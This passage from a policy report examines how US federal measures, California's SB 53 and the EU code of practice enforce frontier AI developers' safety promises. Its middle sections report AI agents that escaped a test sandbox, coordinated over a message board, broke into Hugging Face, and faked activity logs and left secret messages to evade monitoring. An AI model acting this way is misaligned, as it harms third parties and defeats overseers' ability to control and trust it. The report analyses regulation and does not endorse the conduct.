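The June episode was a poor way to improve safety, however, because nobody outside the government knew what a developer had to do to avoid it. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two accounts are not independent.

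The deterrence calculation assumed that a company that does the safety work escapes punishment. But a company's incentive to do the work depends on how much the work lowers its chance of punishment. Suppose a published rule gives a careless developer a 20% chance of a ban that would cost it $500 million, and a careful developer no chance. Being careful then saves $100 million in expected losses. If officials instead use undisclosed criteria, and a careful developer still has an 18% chance of a ban, its expected loss is $90 million even when it is careful. Being careful then saves only $10 million, which is less than a week of testing costs, so the developer might gain more by spending the money on lobbyists.

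A company can also challenge a known rule in court, and its rivals can learn from each case what to avoid. The 2023 reporting duty was weak, but it had a published threshold and penalty, and Commerce gave the public a month to comment on the quarterly system. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies. By late June, some people in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

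The administration has good reason to keep the tests secret, because publishing them would reveal methods of attack and developers could train their models to pass. Those reasons do not justify withholding the deadlines, the criteria for restricting a model or any route of appeal. These details also do not need to change as fast as the technology does.

Discretion also makes it impossible to tell a safety measure from a political one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing, but noted that the company wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress accepted that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and it has not published the evidence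 that would show whether it acted because of the model or because of that dispute. The Center wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. It regards two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a system. A separate House bill would require certain models to be evaluated before release.

### Subpoenas and an accord

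The Federal Trade Commission has used an older and better-defined power, its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission may be able to treat a broken safety promise as deceptive if customers relied on it. It had this power throughout the period when nobody seemed able to enforce the companies' commitments. However, it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement and must obtain an order before it can penalise a repeat.

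On 29 September the administration returned to voluntary pledges with the accord that Trump called "morally binding". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not. The accord at first contained no dates. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

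Each company must also set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, the deadline for hiring auditors (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and Stan reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors will check. In Gujarat, by contrast, honest audits worked partly because the inspectors had a fixed limit to measure against.

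The next table classifies the federal measures by what they require of developers, how the government can check this, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

| Measure | Duty on developers | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Report large training runs, security measures and test results | Power to inspect records and premises and take testimony | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and court orders |
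| Testing agreements with CAISI and its predecessor, since 2024 | None beyond the agreement | Government tests of models | None |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | None | None | None for developers; lawsuits and lost funding for states |
| Early-access order, June 2026 | None | Government tests, if the developer agrees | None in the order |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Keep the models from foreign users | Unpublished | Fines and prison under export law |
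| Trade commission's investigation, 2026 | Answer subpoenas, and do not deceive consumers | Documents and testimony | Court orders, and fines for breaching them |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None; a pledge to create safety teams and hire auditors | Auditors whom the companies choose | None |

No measure in the table requires a developer to run a particular safety test or meet a safety standard. The strongest sanction is for breaking a rule about who may use a model, and the measures that deal most directly with safety work have no sanction.

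### Did developers behave differently after the retreat?

Several of the lapses described earlier came within six months of the revocation, including the late or missing model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. In April 2025 OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to rivals. This is roughly the sequence one would expect if federal enforcement had been holding the companies to their promises.

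But the revoked order had never required any of those documents. It required companies to report privately to the Commerce Department, so a developer could have complied fully without publishing a system card. The order was in force in 2024 when OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o, and at the end of that year, when Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House. The lapses therefore began before the order was revoked, and its reporting requirement would not have prevented them.

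It is also hard to infer cause from the dates. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so companies could have adjusted as soon as he won the election in November 2024, or even after Newsom's veto that September. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation, giving American developers a cheap and capable Chinese rival. Comparing companies' conduct before and after that date therefore cannot separate the effects of the two events. When Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they had loosened their pledges, they cited competitors, not federal policy.

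Some cooperation even increased after the revocation. Weeks later, in February 2025, several companies published their first safety frameworks because they had promised to at the Seoul summit. The number of developers with federal testing agreements rose from two to five, although the administration's change in attitude in 2026 may partly explain the later agreements.

The retreat could still have mattered by changing what companies expected. King's work on the chemical industry suggests that self-regulation works best under a threat of government rules, and in 2025 Washington was removing that threat and trying to stop the states from making their own rules. A company that had been testing carefully to head off legislation would have had less reason to continue. This is a plausible account of why promises weakened in 2025, but there is no direct evidence for it, since companies do not announce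 when they stop worrying about regulators. The one clear loss was in what the government itself knew about the industry, because after January 2025 no order required developers to send the Commerce Department their test results. The earlier reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testing behind them declined.

The events of June 2026 are much better evidence that government pressure can change what a developer does. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic and cited the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also attributed the decision to pressure from the administration. The decision changed who could use GPT-5.6 and when, but nothing OpenAI announced suggests that it ran more tests or added safeguards because of the request. Limiting a release was not new either, since Anthropic had restricted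 Mythos in April, two months before any federal order dealt with it.

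## What can California's SB 53 enforce, and what happened when it was tested?

California's SB 53 is a published rule that companies can read in advance. Federal officials had no such rule when they acted against Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can fine a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, even if no one is harmed. The law was tested twice in its first year. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

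### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those still in training if the developer intends to use that much. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic notice about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company can't be fined under it for breaching these duties, even if its model is very capable.

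It is unclear which models pass the computing threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when the law passed. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, which reported the remark, took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, so she may not have been talking about computing power. OpenAI has behaved as if the law applies to it. When the watchdog group accused it in February, it said it was "confident in our compliance" and did not argue that it was exempt.

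Both could be right, because Bauer-Kahan was describing September 2025 and developers have since trained larger models. The law also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which puts more models over the threshold. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular model meets it, because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much computing they used. Legislators seem to have foreseen this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces. The largest developers are probably covered by now, but one that contested a fine could make the state prove that the law applied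 to it.

### Promises that become duties

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model crosses one, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. The framework must also address risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

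The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model contributes by helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

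SB 53 sets almost no standard for how good the framework has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called it a "very light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards. For instance, a company has to describe how it approaches outside assessment, but could presumably write that it seldom uses any. The law does penalize a company for not following what it wrote. A company whose framework promises two weeks of testing before each release breaks the law if it tests for only one, while a company that promises testing "as appropriate" can comply with almost any amount. The companies that made the firmest promises before 2026 therefore took on the most legal risk.

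A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That wording seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to a month later. Even so, the duty to justify changes publicly would have applied to some of the unannounced revisions that Zhu found.

The rules on individual models are firmer. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card counts if it contains this information. Publishing the card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model passed the computing threshold. A substantially modified model also needs a report, but the company describes in its own framework how it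 decides what counts as substantial. Google and the Midas Project, the watchdog group that challenged it over Deep Think, could therefore have the same dispute under SB 53.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The law offers no such defence for breaking the framework itself, which matters for the complaint against OpenAI.

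### How the state would find out

SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models. Officials get their information mainly from documents companies publish, confidential reports companies send them, and employees who report concerns.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and outsiders will see only anonymised annual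 summaries, starting in 2027.

The state has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections are strong but cover few people, because a "covered employee" is someone whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who finds a problem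 has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Legislators had narrowed several of these provisions to meet opponents' objections. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

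At $10 million each, two proven violations would have removed the $19 million that the hypothetical developer gains by skipping a week of tests. At the lower fine of $1 million, it takes about 20, and the statute does not specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or 30. SB 53 is still stronger than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state does not have to wait for harm or an imminent threat before fining a developer for skipping tests that its framework promised.

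### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

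OpenAI replied that the framework had not required them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's argument that they were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests had found no such autonomy in the model and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

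However, OpenAI also described the framework's wording as "ambiguous". The phrase "in conjunction with" came from the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using proxy tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that he saw no ambiguity after reading the documents.

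SB 53 protects OpenAI less than the company's answer suggests. The good-faith defence would excuse a misleading statement about compliance if it came from a sincere and reasonable misreading of the framework, but it does not excuse breaking the framework. If the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI also had to publish an amended framework and justify the change. A court would first have to decide what the original words meant. It might interpret unclear wording against OpenAI because the company wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or it might refuse to impose a penalty for breaking an unclear rule, which would reward vague drafting.

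No court has ruled on the dispute. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has apparently announced no action on the complaint since. The office may have found OpenAI's reading persuasive, lacked the expertise to challenge the autonomy tests, or judged that a fine of about $1 million was not worth the litigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. SB 53 did at least change what outsiders could argue about. Google had answered the group's questions about Deep Think as a matter of public relations, but OpenAI had to defend its reading of a text that was now legally binding.

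### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure this accurately, it had switched off their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents "were told to hack", but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

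According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

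At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the hack clearly falls outside three of them.

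| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list, but the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
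| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that, and thereby demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputable |

The last kind of incident requires no injury. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception meant to evade monitoring. The law excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is broader than the actual wording. The state's better argument is that the deception did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of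 catastrophe. Experts could reasonably disagree, because hundreds of agents had just attacked a company without supervision.

Snow also testified before late August, when METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. SB 53 allows a developer to amend a report it has filed, but that provision doesn't apply if the developer never filed one. The Office of Emergency Services may review reports from the public, but the law gives it no power to demand a company's records. It therefore had to judge the incident largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose.

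Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Snow's answer settled only whether OpenAI owed the state a report on the break-in, not whether it had complied with the rest of the law. An incident below the reporting threshold can still involve a misleading statement about the company's safeguards or a breach of its framework, which has to cover risks from internal use.

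### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from the METR and Redwood investigation, which SB 53 did not require. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

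Because of these limits, the investigation left out most of what an enforcement agency would want to know. Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about the company's organisational failures, and that "what OpenAI knew and when" remained an open question. OpenAI chose both the investigators and the questions, which even Gujarat's factories could not do. The investigation still produced findings that embarrassed the company, including the faked logs, so invited scrutiny was better than none, but OpenAI could have refused to invite anyone.

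### The Attorney General sues

Attorneys general from other states said in a joint letter on 4 August that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco against the company and the foundation that controls it.

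The suit relies on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring customers and the public that its tests were secure.

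During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Most of the incidents may have been trivial. SB 53 would rarely require a company to report such an event unless someone was hurt, so the state needed a formal investigation to learn the number. According to the complaint, OpenAI still answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents in detail.

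OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which lends his first point some support. But a danger common across an industry can still be unlawful, and the other companies may face suits too. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). They could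 not have sued under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek its fines.

The older law also offers remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides fines for breaches of its safety rules but no court orders to stop them. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. One defendant's fines would reach $19 million at 7,600 violations. A court could count that many, since California courts have sometimes treated each misled customer as a separate violation, and OpenAI has more than a billion users. But the state would first have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and their connection to an attack on Hugging Face is indirect. The nuisance claim is also novel, and Bonta has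 to persuade a court that testing software inside a company can interfere with the public's rights.

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but no court has yet ruled on them. The suit shows that a state can pursue a developer without an AI-specific law, and SB 53 expressly preserves such remedies. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and only because the agents had reached a victim that noticed. An escape that harmed nobody outside OpenAI would probably have stayed private.

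### The restructuring agreement

California already had a binding agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, explains that Bonta's consent to the company's 2025 restructuring as a for-profit business came with security commitments. One commitment requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

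Such an agreement avoids two of SB 53's weaknesses. It names OpenAI, so its coverage doesn't depend on how much computing a model used, and the company cannot rewrite it alone. But the reviewers work inside OpenAI, and if they examine a model only when it is ready for release, their review would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during testing. The agreement also depends on leverage that states seldom have. OpenAI needed Bonta's consent because a charity controlled it, and most of its rivals have never needed similar consent.

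In May 2026, before the attack, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit the agreement after evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). Its main concern was that the agreement failed to protect the nonprofit's mission and charitable assets. Bonta's lawsuit therefore also tests his earlier judgement that OpenAI's commitments were adequate.

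### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways". The bill's text largely supports him on reporting, if the models passed its size thresholds. It required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into a platform for AI models did not make mass casualties more likely, but it would have found it harder to avoid reporting than under SB 53, where three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm.

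The bill's text gives less support to the idea that it would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted training and evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill would have required the company to be able to shut its models down promptly, but that ability does not help a developer that has not noticed the problem. An auditor might have found the weak monitoring, but the first audits were due during 2026, so some companies could have reached July without one.

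Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have been fined up to $100 million after the attack, if the state had proved a violation and the court had treated the access to customers' data as theft. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Wiener had an interest in defending SB 1047, his own vetoed bill, and he was running for Congress when he made the claim. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that he had signed SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated".

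### Calls for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after acknowledging its part in the attack, OpenAI asked California to update SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as break-ins. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The proposal addresses the gap that the incident exposed, since most of SB 53's public reporting begins when a model is released. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025.

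The request makes commercial sense for OpenAI, which said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A common rule would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could create a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. Legislators could avoid most of that problem by keeping the $500 million revenue threshold. Someone would also need to check that companies complied with a duty to monitor. OpenAI had already assured the public that it was monitoring its tests, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face for more than two days.

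Ziosi reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks modelled on SB 53, each stricter in some respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, that a new state office would oversee them, and that fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the incident, and $3 million is a small sum for a frontier developer. The specialist office may matter more, because California left the Hugging Face decision to an emergency agency that had no power to investigate.

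Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, which neither California nor OpenAI's restructuring agreement does. Under SB 315, a company in OpenAI's position could no longer refuse outside evaluators. Whether those evaluators could ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask would depend on who sets the terms.

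## How far does the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI reach?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act calls these companies "providers", and following the code is one way for them to show that they comply. A provider that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and faces the same maximum fines as one that signs.

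California's SB 53 mostly holds a developer to its own safety framework, but the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still break EU law because the framework was too weak.

### The duties in the Act

Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used in training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office supervises these providers.

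Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. It sets no minimum revenue. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This power partly addresses Newsom's complaint that a size limit misses small but dangerous models.

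Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The AI Office should therefore hear about the model before its release.

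### What the code adds

The code spells out these duties, which the Act states in a few sentences. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. The framework defines levels of risk and states which ones the company will accept. Before releasing a model, the company has to identify what could go wrong, test for it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The company should send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases, and has to update its framework and reports as the risks change. It also commits to protecting the model's weights from theft by outsiders and insiders.

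Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model too. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and found none. The code goes further than SB 53, which only requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. But each developer appoints its own evaluator, much as factories in Gujarat used to choose their auditors. Regulators are also still working out who is qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the expertise and independence that evaluators need.

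Signatories must make a first report of a serious incident within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that after such an incident they must also reassess the model's risks and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

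### Who signed and what they gained

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta did not sign the code.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan had a point about scope, because the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not explicitly require them to use outside evaluators. His point about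 uncertainty is weaker, because without the code Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy the Act's much broader wording.

The Commission also treats signatories more gently. Its guidelines promise them increased trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, as Christoph reports. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In the deterrence model, signing lowers both the chance of punishment, *p*, and its size, *F*. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme likewise received fewer planned inspections than non-members. Extra trust makes sense if signatories are more careful, but a company with something to hide also has the most to gain from it.

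Signing the code does not protect a company that breaches the Act. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a commitment in the code, but the broken commitment would be good evidence that the company was not meeting the corresponding legal duty.

### A year of duties without fines

In the year from 2 August 2025, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, the AI Office by its own account received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its account does not include the number of dialogues, the companies that took part or what they changed as a result. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the supervision as "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw some of it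 directly, but providers may also view a lenient regulator more generously than outsiders would.

Outsiders could at least check whether companies had published the required summaries of their training content. Many had published only sketchy ones or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. When the AI Office gained the power to demand answers, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some may have had a lawful excuse, because older models have a later deadline. But companies evidently do not always answer a regulator's informal questions.

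### The powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers that Christoph describes as escalating from requests for documents to orders affecting a model's sale. The table lists these powers and their publicly known use up to 6 December 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand documents and explanations | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in October |
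| Model evaluations | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code | None |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit a model's availability in the EU or take it off the market | None, though a spokesperson mentioned it in September |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

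The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million, because that amount is then higher than the percentage limit. A start-up with turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30% of its turnover. This partly corrects the weakness of percentage fines against a small developer with a very capable model.

The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. The hypothetical developer with $30 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $900 million by refusing to hand over documents, the same as if the documents proved a serious breach. It might still refuse if it expected a smaller fine for obstruction than for the breach. The AI Office can reduce this incentive by testing the model itself and pursuing the breach anyway.

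An order to withdraw a model applies only in the EU. If the hypothetical developer earns a quarter of its new model's $1 billion a year there, a ten-week withdrawal would cost it about $48 million, compared with $190 million for a worldwide ban. The chance of an EU withdrawal would have to be at least 40% to deter the company from skipping a week of testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting sales was among the Act's strongest tools, but that a provider could say it had already shut the model down and moved to another.

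If the Commission finds a systemic risk and the provider offers to address it, the Commission can also settle the case by making the offer legally binding. This would avoid years of litigation, but a weak settlement would also end the inquiry.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. It asked about training data and copyright, and it also asked some providers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

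The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

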